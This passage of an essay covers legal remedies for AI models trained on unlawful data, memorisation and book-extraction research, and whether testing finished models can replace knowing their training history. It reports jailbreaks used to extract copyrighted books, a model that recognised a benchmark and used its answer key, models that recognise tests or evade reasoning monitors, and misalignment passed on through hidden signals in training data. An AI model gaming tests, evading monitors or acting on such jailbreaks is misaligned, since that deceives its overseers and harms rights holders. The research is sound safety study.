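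The Rite Aid order mixes the two remedies. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used face recognition, but the order covered models derived from the photos and videos the company had collected. As worded, the order would not have covered the software that misidentified shoppers if that software had learned nothing from those images.

Keeping the two apart helps show when payment can be enough. A developer can compensate authors for taking their books, but paying can't make a dangerous model safe. Deleting a model over its training data is harder to justify, because deletion has to be a sensible way to recover a gain or stop a continuing harm. Lee doubts that it often is. The wrongdoer may be a data supplier who loses nothing, while the loss falls on a hospital that innocently built its booking system on the model. A further problem is whether a deletion order should also cover later models.

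### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires deleting a model if any of its training data was unlawful, regardless of how much data that was, whether the developer knew, or what the model is worth. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would have required deleting the whole model over 0.000009% of its data. A single unlawful 500-word blog post would also have been enough to require deletion.

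Supporters of deletion often call it "algorithmic disgorgement". In ordinary law, *disgorgement* makes wrongdoers hand over the profit from a wrong, so a court has to connect the two. Wilf-Townsend argues that deleting GPT-4 over one book would fail this requirement, since the model would write code and translate documents almost as well had it not been trained on that book.

The proposed replacement is a test for judges, which regulators could also use:

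1. Estimate roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate.
2. If most of it did not, ask how culpable the developer was. Knowing or repeated violations can justify a harsher remedy than the value of the data would.
3. Compare the harm to the victim if the model survives with the harm to the developer and the public if it doesn't.
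4. Ask whether something milder would work, such as further training, filters on the model's output, technical removal of the data, or a fee each time the model produces something too close to the owner's work.

The third step uses an analogy from land disputes. Suppose a builder puts up an office block and a surveyor then finds that one wall stands a few inches over the boundary. Courts usually let the wall stay and make the builder pay for the strip of land if the intrusion is small, removing it would be very expensive, and the builder didn't know about it. They are much less lenient with a builder who knew.

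Model P would do badly on this test. All of its books came from a pirate site, so the pirated data is probably responsible for most of its value, and the company knew it was using pirated books. The company could reply that much of the value came from its own engineering and computing, which is why Lemley would be reluctant to stop sales of such a product, but engineers can't train a language model without text.

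Even so, a deletion order needn't end in deletion. In a private lawsuit, the authors could sell the company their right to enforce the order. If Model P is worth $100 million to the company and the authors would accept $20 million, both sides gain from any price in between. The order would give the authors far more bargaining power than they had when the company took their books. A regulator can't easily make such a deal, because it would be accepting money to overlook a violation, and it wouldn't know how much the victims wanted the model gone.

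### A $100 million model with 0.1% unlawful data

The argument against a "no bad bytes" rule is that deleting a model can cost a company far more than the unlawful data was worth to it. Suppose a model is worth $100 million and 0.1% of its training data was unlawful. If every part of the data contributed equally, the unlawful part added $100,000, but deleting the model would cost the company the full $100 million.

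The threat of deletion would be expensive even if no court ordered it. If the owner of $100,000 worth of data had a 10% chance of winning a deletion order, the company might reasonably pay up to $10 million to settle. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "holdup" problem and expects it to attract weak claims.

But a small share of the data can matter more than its size suggests. If the 0.1% consisted of the only medical scans with specialists' notes, the model might be worth $5 million less without it. Small claims also add up. If a thousand owners each supplied 0.1% of the data, the company could truthfully tell each of them that it would hardly miss their share, even though together they supplied all of it. Wilf-Townsend proposes bringing such owners together in one lawsuit, as *Bartz* did.

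Supporters of deletion can reply that $100,000 is the wrong penalty, because many companies never get caught. Let *G* be what a company gains by taking the data, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of being caught. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, so taking the data stops being profitable only when *F* is at least *G*/*p*. For a gain of $100,000, the necessary penalty is:

- $500,000 if the chance of being caught is one in five
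- $10 million if it is one in 100
- $100 million if it is one in 1,000

So deletion is a penalty of the right size for this company only if its chance of being caught was one in a thousand. Wilf-Townsend accepts that penalties should rise when offenders often escape, but argues that they must still bear some relation to the harm.

By the same reasoning, deletion may not deter companies that took a lot. Let *V* be the value of the model, *s* the share of that value that came from unlawful data, and *p* the chance of being caught. The company gains *s* × *V* and expects to lose *p* × *V*, so deletion removes the expected profit only if *p* is at least as large as *s*. If the model is worth $100 million, half of that value came from unlawful data, and the chance of being caught is one in five, the company expects to gain $50 million and lose $20 million. Deletion alone wouldn't deter it. A rule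 of automatic deletion is therefore most excessive for companies that took very little, and can be too weak for those that took the most.

Deletion looks like a stronger deterrent if the company could have got the data lawfully, because taking it unlawfully then saved only money and time. If licences for that half of the data would have cost $15 million, a one-in-five chance of losing a $100 million model would make buying them the better choice.

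### Sparing courts a valuation

These calculations assume that someone knows what the unlawful data was worth. Kaminski objects in Jotwell that asking courts to work this out could undo some of the main benefits of deletion. Judges often refuse to put any price on a loss of privacy, and a company accused of misusing data has good reason to argue that the data was worthless. A court can order deletion without valuing the data. Deletion also stops any harm the model is still doing, whereas a company that has paid a fine can carry on as before.

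Kaminski adds that the FTC began using deletion more often after the Supreme Court limited the agency's power to recover money in 2021. Wilf-Townsend thinks the agency can still order deletion because it is forward-looking and involves no payment. For a regulator in that position, the practical alternative to deletion may be a much weaker remedy rather than a carefully measured fine.

Wilf-Townsend replies that a rough estimate is often enough. Nobody needs an expert to see that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* accounts for very little of GPT-4's value, or that Cambridge Analytica's targeting tools depended heavily on the Facebook data. This is a good answer for very large general models and for small specialised ones, but it is much less helpful when a company trains a lawful general model further on unlawful data. Suppose a company adds 10,000 stolen patient records to a general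 model and sells the result to hospitals. The records are a tiny fraction of the model's training text, but they may be the only reason a hospital would buy it. The two sides' experts could disagree by tens of millions of dollars over what the records contributed, and Kaminski's objection would be serious.

But deletion isn't necessarily the right answer just because the records are hard to value. It may be far too harsh or, if the company was unlikely to be caught, too lenient, and a judge who orders it without an estimate won't know which. Deletion also works badly once a developer has published a model's weights, because an order against the developer doesn't bind the thousands of people who already have copies.

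Statutory damages avoid the valuation in a different way. The *Bartz* settlement paid a sum for every work on the list, so the total depended on the number of books taken rather than on how much each had improved a model. The method is still rough because the legal range is so wide. A developer that pirated 1,000 registered books could owe $750,000 at the common rate or $150 million at the maximum, which is more than the $100 million model is worth. Judges would have to choose a figure, but they could base it on the developer's conduct, which is easier to establish than the contribution of a single novel.

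### Whether $1.5 billion is enough

Whether the *Bartz* settlement will deter other developers depends on how much they would save through piracy and how likely they are to be caught. Alsup's ruling allows a company to buy print books, scan them and train on the scans. If that costs $30 a book, doing it for all 482,460 works would have cost about $14.5 million, so a penalty of $1.5 billion makes piracy unprofitable if the chance of being caught is above about 1%. Anthropic downloaded many more books than that. If it would have needed to buy five million, it saved $150 million, and the chance of being caught would have to be above 10%. It also saved the time that buying and scanning would have taken.

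The result changes if training requires a licence. At $3,000 a book, licences for the works on the list would have cost about $1.45 billion. A developer that expected to pay $1.5 billion if caught would then save money by pirating the books, unless it was almost certain to be caught. The settlement is a heavy penalty compared with the low price of buying the books, but it is only slightly more than licences would have cost at $3,000 each.

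Raising the penalty works only if the company can pay it. Suppose a court awards the authors $60 million against a start-up whose only asset is a model worth $100 million. On the debt view, the start-up should sell the model and pay them, because deleting it would leave the authors with nothing.

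## Does a trained model still contain what was taken?

Selling a model to pay the authors makes sense only if the model isn't a copy of their books. If it is, the start-up repeats the wrong by passing the books to a new owner. A developer would also repeat the wrong each time it let someone download the weights.

Several arguments about Model P depend on whether it still contains what was taken. Lemley would usually leave a product on sale when it contains nothing copied. Shoemaker compares an image generator to a visitor's notes on the sculptures in the Louvre, which works only if the generator doesn't also contain copies of the works. On the product view, a wrong done in making a system isn't a property of the system, but a pirated text inside its weights would be, so people who judge only the finished system would have to take that text into account.

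In the strict version of the case, Model P and Model L contain the same amount of the books' text. Model L's developer may have bought the right to keep and distribute that text, but Model P's developer has no such right.

### How researchers measure memorisation

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) separates three things that people often confuse. A model has *memorised* a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Someone *extracts* the passage by getting the model to write it out. *Market substitution* happens when people use a copy instead of buying the original. Extracting a long passage proves that the model memorised it, because the text has to come from the weights. But a model may also have memorised text that nobody has extracted, and extraction doesn't show that anyone would use the model to avoid buying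 a novel.

The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its chance of writing the whole continuation is the product of its chances of getting each token right, given everything before it:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

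If every token has a probability of 0.99, *P* is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, and the model will recite the passage in about three tries out of five. At 0.9 per token, *P* is about 0.005, or one try in 200. At 0.5, it is less than one in a quadrillion. A model that has only learned to write good English often spreads its probability over several possible next words, so it will almost never produce 50 particular tokens in a row by luck.

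### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models whose developers had published the weights. The books came from the pirated Books3 dataset, and the researchers picked half at random. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculating at each step how likely the model was to continue the text correctly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in 1,000, which requires a probability of about 0.87 for a typical token.

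To check that good guesses weren't being counted as memory, they also ran the method on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely passage had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. On average it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages the researchers sampled from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Using some simple code and the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got it to write out almost the entire 304-page *Harry Potter* book. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

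A model doesn't always memorise a book it was trained on. Three models trained on Books3 memorised very different amounts of *Harry Potter*. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would recite at least half the time covered 43% of the book, compared with 4.4% for Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model, and 0.08% for the smaller Pythia 12B. Developers affect how much a model memorises through choices such as whether to remove duplicate texts from the training data.

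Llama 3.1 70B holds *Harry Potter* but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. None of the models yielded as much as 0.4% of Kadrey's novel. These results don't fit what either side usually argues in court, where authors' lawyers describe models as giant copying machines and developers' lawyers say that models hold only statistical correlations.

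But the results differed between the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books. Using longer prompts, the researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Meta's expert had told the court that Llama would reproduce no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the researchers extracted the book in pieces of about 37 words. Still, anyone who heard only the expert's figure would badly underestimate how much of Coates's book the weights contain.

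Because the results vary so much from book to book, Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a poor way to bring claims about memorisation. *Bartz* worked as a class action because the claim was about downloading, and Anthropic had downloaded every book on the list in the same way.

### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse requests for long copyrighted texts, and many also screen its answers. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested such safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until given a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.

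The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Jailbreak | Cost of the extraction run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No | $8.16 |
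| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. It is also weak evidence about ordinary books, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Even so, most of their attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and their attempts on *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan, failed. All four companies have since released newer models, and the figures may not hold for them.

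GPT-4.1's low figure reflects its safeguards as well as how much text it had memorised. It refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers could extract other memorised text by starting again from later chapters.

Few readers would get a novel by extracting it from a model. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude cost far more than a paperback. Extracting it from Gemini cost less than a paperback but missed almost a quarter of the text, and pirate sites offer the whole book for free. So although the experiments are strong evidence that these models contained copies of a few books, they are weak evidence that those copies reduced sales.

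Some of the most striking figures on memorisation are unreliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on particular authors' books, then tested them on 81 books held back from that training. It reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. But that figure counts every run of five matching words across 100 attempts at each excerpt, and some runs that short will match by luck. If each word in a run has a one-in-four chance of matching, a run of 37 words would practically never match by luck, but a run of five would match about once in 1,000 tries, and a book with 300 excerpts gets 30,000 tries.

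Cooper raises this objection to short matches and adds two more. The prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the book's wording, and the researchers didn't report a control test on books the models had never seen. Cooper decided to publish the criticism after people planning copyright lawsuits asked about citing the results. Cooper isn't a neutral judge, having co-written both of the other extraction studies, but the control test is clearly missing and the researchers could run it. Cooper also accepts that the study found some genuine matches hundreds of words long, and thinks it very plausible that further training could reveal a lot of hidden memorisation.

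### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped two copyright claims before judgment. It dropped the claim about training because it couldn't link the training to the UK, and dropped the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK.

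Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making the model's weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that the company didn't allege that the model stored Getty's photographs.

The High Court rejected this in November 2025. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the UK's copyright statute. But the judge held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy, and that exposure to the photographs during training didn't make the weights one. Wiggin (2025) quotes the judge's description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

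This is close to a pure product test, since the judge asked what the model contained, not how Stability had made it. The answer rested on evidence that these weights had never stored Getty's pictures (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*), so a claimant who could extract a photograph from a model would have a much better case. Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability liable after all, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

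### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

On 11 November 2025 a Munich court reached the opposite result. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)* reports GEMA's argument that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word.

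The court held that OpenAI copied the lyrics twice, by storing them in the model's weights and by showing them to users. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* calls these memorisation and regurgitation. According to CMS, the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could still produce them in recognisable form.

German law lets people copy works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to training the model. On this reasoning, a developer may copy a song to analyse it but may not build a product that keeps the song.

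The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for lyrics that appeared in answers, because simple prompts had been enough to produce them, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. Cooper and colleagues suggest something similar for US law, where they think the case against a developer is stronger when an ordinary request produces the text than when someone has to run thousands of prompts to get it. By that standard, the case over *Harry Potter* would be stronger against Grok's developer than against OpenAI.

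An appeal against the ruling was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. By then the same court had also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, whose model generates songs, though that decision isn't final either. In the Suno case the court compared memorisation to saving a picture as a JPEG or a song as an MP3, which stores it as numbers and discards some detail.

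A JPEG is also only numbers, so comparing a model to one answers the claim that weights can't be copies because they are only numbers. But a JPEG reliably reproduces one picture, while a model reproduces a text only with some probability, and only when given the right prompt. The comparison therefore fits Llama 3.1 70B very well for *Harry Potter* but hardly at all for *Sandman Slim*.

The conflict between the Suno ruling and *Getty* is smaller than the direct contradiction that The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes. GEMA argued that the models stored particular works and could produce them, while Getty never claimed that its photographs were in the weights. If some models memorise some works and not others, both courts could be right about the facts before them.

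American courts haven't so far accepted that a model is itself a copy or adaptation of its training data. Cooper and colleagues think Llama 3.1 70B could count as an adaptation of *Harry Potter*. If it does, each download might be an unlawful distribution of the book, and they conservatively assume a million downloads. Fair use could still protect the model, but more easily if the developer kept the weights private and released only outputs that don't reproduce the book. The law would then be harsher on developers who share their models openly, and Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that.

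### Ways to take data back out

If a model does contain someone's work, its developer can try to remove only that work, whereas the FTC's deletion orders require giving up the whole model. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main removal methods and what each can guarantee.

*Retraining* from scratch without the disputed text gives the firmest guarantee that the new model does not contain it, but it is also the most expensive method. Developers can cut the cost by saving versions of the model during training and restarting from the last one that predates the text. Even then, the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt software that customers have built on the old one. The guarantee also covers only what the developer removed. Copies from other sites can remain in the training data, as *New York Times* text did in Fan and colleagues' filtered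 corpus, and a model that was never trained on a novel can still memorise its famous passages from quotations.

Developers can remove a book with less retraining if they *split the data*, training many small models on separate parts and combining their answers. They then drop or retrain only the model trained on that book. This removes the book as surely as retraining the whole system, but developers have to set it up in advance, and the combined system may be slower and less accurate than a single large model. The method also helps less when disputed books are scattered across the data. If 100 of them fall at random among 100 parts, about 63 parts will contain at least one. Developers can avoid this by putting all the doubtful books in a few parts, but only if they know in advance which books those are.

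In *approximate unlearning*, the developer estimates how the disputed text shifted the existing model's weights and tries to reverse the shift, often adding random noise to cover errors in the estimate. For simple models, mathematicians can calculate how much information might remain. For large language models, the developer can only test, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A developer who tested only with short prompts could easily conclude that most of the book was gone.

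A developer can also remove too much. Achille and colleagues point out that a model that has forgotten one photograph of a dog should still recognise the dog in it, as a model that had never seen the photograph would. Likewise, a model without the text of *Harry Potter* should still be able to identify Harry, since thousands of reviews mention him. Forcing a model to do badly on the disputed material isn't the same as making it forget that material, and may even help an attacker find what the developer tried to hide.

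*Output filters* block answers that come too close to a protected work, without changing the weights. They can help in court, since Getty dropped its claim about outputs once Stability had blocked the prompts. Developers may also need them whatever the legal status of the weights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini. But a filter that stops every request in a test may fail on the next one, as Ahmed and colleagues showed by getting past the safeguards of commercial models. A filter on a company's servers also has no effect on weights that other people have downloaded.

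### Whether clean outputs cure unlawful copying

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even perfectly removing a text from a model wouldn't make unlawful training lawful. They reject an assumption they call *output equivalence*, that a model complies with the law if it behaves exactly like one that never saw the disputed data. For the sake of argument, they grant that the cleaned model gives every possible answer with the same probability as a model retrained without the text.

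Their first reason is that infringement is complete as soon as someone makes the copy. A thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft. Their second reason is that US law counts something as a copy if it is stable and a machine can recover the work from it. Weights are stable files, so they are still a copy even if a filter hides the text. They also argue that a contract can bind a developer independently of copyright. If a developer agreed to use articles only for non-commercial purposes and then trained a commercial model on them, changing the model's answers doesn't undo the breach.

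The first reason is sound where the original copying was unlawful. But Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found training to be fair use in their cases. The argument is much stronger against Anthropic's pirated library, which Alsup did not excuse. Even there, the fact that the company owes something for the past doesn't by itself mean that anyone should stop using a cleaned model.

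The second reason works well against filters, because the text is still in the weights and someone may extract it. It is less convincing against perfect removal. If the cleaned model answers every prompt just as a retrained model would, no prompt can recover the book, and there is little reason to call the weights a copy of it.

### Which positions gain

If memorisation is rare, the product view looks better, because most models will contain nothing that belongs to most authors. Authors can still complain about what the developer did, but the complaint gives customers less reason to avoid the model.

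If memorisation is common, people who object to a model's wrongful origin can also object to the finished model, because it would contain the authors' work. Their opponents couldn't dismiss that argument as the genetic fallacy. The original objection doesn't depend on memorisation, though, because it is to the taking itself.

The evidence so far does not consistently support either side. J. K. Rowling has a strong complaint about the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, while Richard Kadrey can complain only about how Meta got and used his book. Famous authors therefore tend to have the best case that a model contains their work, though they may need the money least.

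The debt view is strongest if developers can reliably remove text from a trained model. A company could then pay for the past copying, remove the books and keep the rest of what it built. If removal is unreliable, one payment may not be enough, and the company would need either a continuing licence from the authors or a new model.

For people who treat a model's development as evidence about safety, memorisation matters mostly as a source of information. It can expose contamination, for example when a model reproduces benchmark questions. Extracting memorised material can also reveal training data that a developer has kept secret, but not how the developer got it. A model will reproduce a novel equally well whether the company scanned a copy it had bought or downloaded one from a pirate site.

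## Can testing the finished model replace knowing its history?

Someone who cares only about safety wants to know whether training gave the model a dangerous trait, such as a habit of deceiving its users, and can leave disputes over pirated books to the courts. If tests could reveal every such trait, knowing the model's history would not help them judge its safety.

Passing *n* tests without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. Even unlimited testing could mislead if the model behaves well because it recognises the tests. Testers may also never look for a trait the model picked up from harmless-looking data.

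### Models that recognise tests

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to it recognising the tests. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the finding as an urgent reason to make its tests more realistic.

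*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a plainer case that Anthropic disclosed the following March. While Claude Opus 4.6 was working through BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, it guessed from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it, so its score partly reflected how well it could recognise a test.

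Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, but a model may also treat a conversation as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Anthropic found signs of suspicion in about 29% of the conversations in its automated behavioural tests. In one, a simulated user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on a darknet market. The model refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, while the tool's descriptions referred to a safety evaluation.

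The 29% includes any conversation with at least one such sign. Of the model's individual replies, 7.6% showed written or unwritten recognition of a test, and another 9.4% were unclear. When Anthropic's staff used the model for their own coding, the tool flagged only seven of about 2,700 replies. That contrast suggests the tool detects something real, though its results agreed only weakly with those of a second detection method.

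Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic checked this in an early version of Mythos Preview by weakening the internal patterns linked to recognising tests. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception hardly changed, and the altered model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, adds that Anthropic considered the 29% rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it understood fairly well how the model behaves in unusual cases. That conclusion is reasonable for this model, provided the alteration removed most of its recognition of tests.

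Later models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which gives a figure of 43% of test transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures count only transcripts in which an AI judge linked the recognition to a particular choice the model made, so they aren't comparable with the 29%.

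cheema complains that Anthropic reports almost nothing about how those choices affected the results. The direction matters as much as the size. A model that suspects a test might refuse a request it would otherwise grant, which makes it look safer than it is. It might also go along with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake, which makes it look more dangerous.

OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

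### From tests to ordinary use

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate at which a model does something in tests minus the rate at which it does it in ordinary use:

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

The tasks and scoring have to be the same in both settings. The definition covers only whether a model behaves differently, not whether it is aware of anything.

In their illustration, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme no more than 10% of the time in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The claim is then false, even though the test result is well below 10%. Nobody knows how realistic a gap of that size is. Vishwarupe and colleagues examine three published incidents, but none includes the measurements needed to calculate the gap.

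Averaging more results can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. If one model misbehaves in every real conversation and never in a test, and another misbehaves half the time in both, each has a 50% misbehavior rate across an equal mix of the two settings. A tester who ran only tests would give the first model a perfect score. To tell the models apart, the tester has to compare the two settings, which means building an imitation of ordinary use that the model treats as real.

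A model that writes a working cyberattack in a test is able to write one, whether or not it recognised the test. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A test without incidents gives much weaker grounds for lowering such an estimate.

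Recognition distorts a result most when the model recognises the tests it would otherwise fail. Suppose a model would help with a dangerous request in 2% of conversations, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 29% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.4%, which is not far from the true rate. If it recognises 95% of the tests in which it would otherwise have helped, they will measure 0.1%. Anthropic found that unwritten suspicion was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing, which are among the scenarios safety researchers care about most. But it saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others.

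Knowing how a developer trained a model can warn testers to expect a gap between its behavior in tests and its behavior elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo trained a model not to act covertly. Covert actions became rarer in tests, but the model also became more aware of its situation. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning about tests, covert actions became more common again. Someone who saw only the low final rate would have had no reason to doubt it. The training history was useful mainly as a reason to run the further test that confirmed the doubt.

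The record of earlier models is weaker evidence. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview relied partly on earlier models having been used for some time without consistently defying instructions. The company gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was much more capable.

### How a student picks up a hidden trait

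Even with a perfectly realistic test, testers find only what they look for. In distillation experiments, student models have acquired traits from a teacher's outputs even when nobody could see the traits in those outputs.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave the effect its name. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. Their best-known experiment had five steps:

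1. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a prompt telling it that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the lists that remained. This copy was the student.
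5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on lists of numbers wasn't enough on its own to produce the preference.

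Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on misalignment as well as a harmless taste for owls. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a version closer to what developers do, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked well-intentioned. The student still became misaligned, while students of normal teachers did not.

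The evidence suggests that the trait did not spread through content the filters missed. The researchers read many examples and asked language models to find the trait, but neither method detected it reliably. They got stronger evidence by changing the student. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students built on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. If the lists had contained a message about owls in any ordinary sense, Qwen2.5 should have learned it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

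### Why imitation can carry more than the task

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a number question is 2*a* + *b*, its enthusiasm for owls is *a*, and both weights start at 0. Someone makes a teacher by raising *a* to 1, so the teacher's answer to the number question becomes 2. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 then learns to answer 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the answer, so *a* rises twice as fast as *b*, and the student ends up with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4. The student therefore has 80% of the teacher's enthusiasm for owls, even though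 it was trained only on the number question.

Let *d* be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *J* record how much each weight influences each output. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, and a training step moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this direction with *d* shows how far the student's step agrees with the teacher's change. It equals |*Jd*|², which can't be negative because it is a square. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because the same weight may then affect the outputs differently in each model.

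The theorem covers only one tiny training step, while real training takes many, and the guaranteed move towards the teacher may be too small to matter. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had only a prompt, so it explains that experiment by analogy at best. But the effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues got a small network to recognise handwritten digits by training it to imitate a teacher's unrelated outputs on images that contained no digits.

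### Replications and disputes

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that the effect was strong in Qwen2.5, weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral. When a Qwen2.5 teacher had a preference for Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. But teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made their students less likely to name those animals. Preferences transferred more weakly through lists of chess moves than through lists of numbers.

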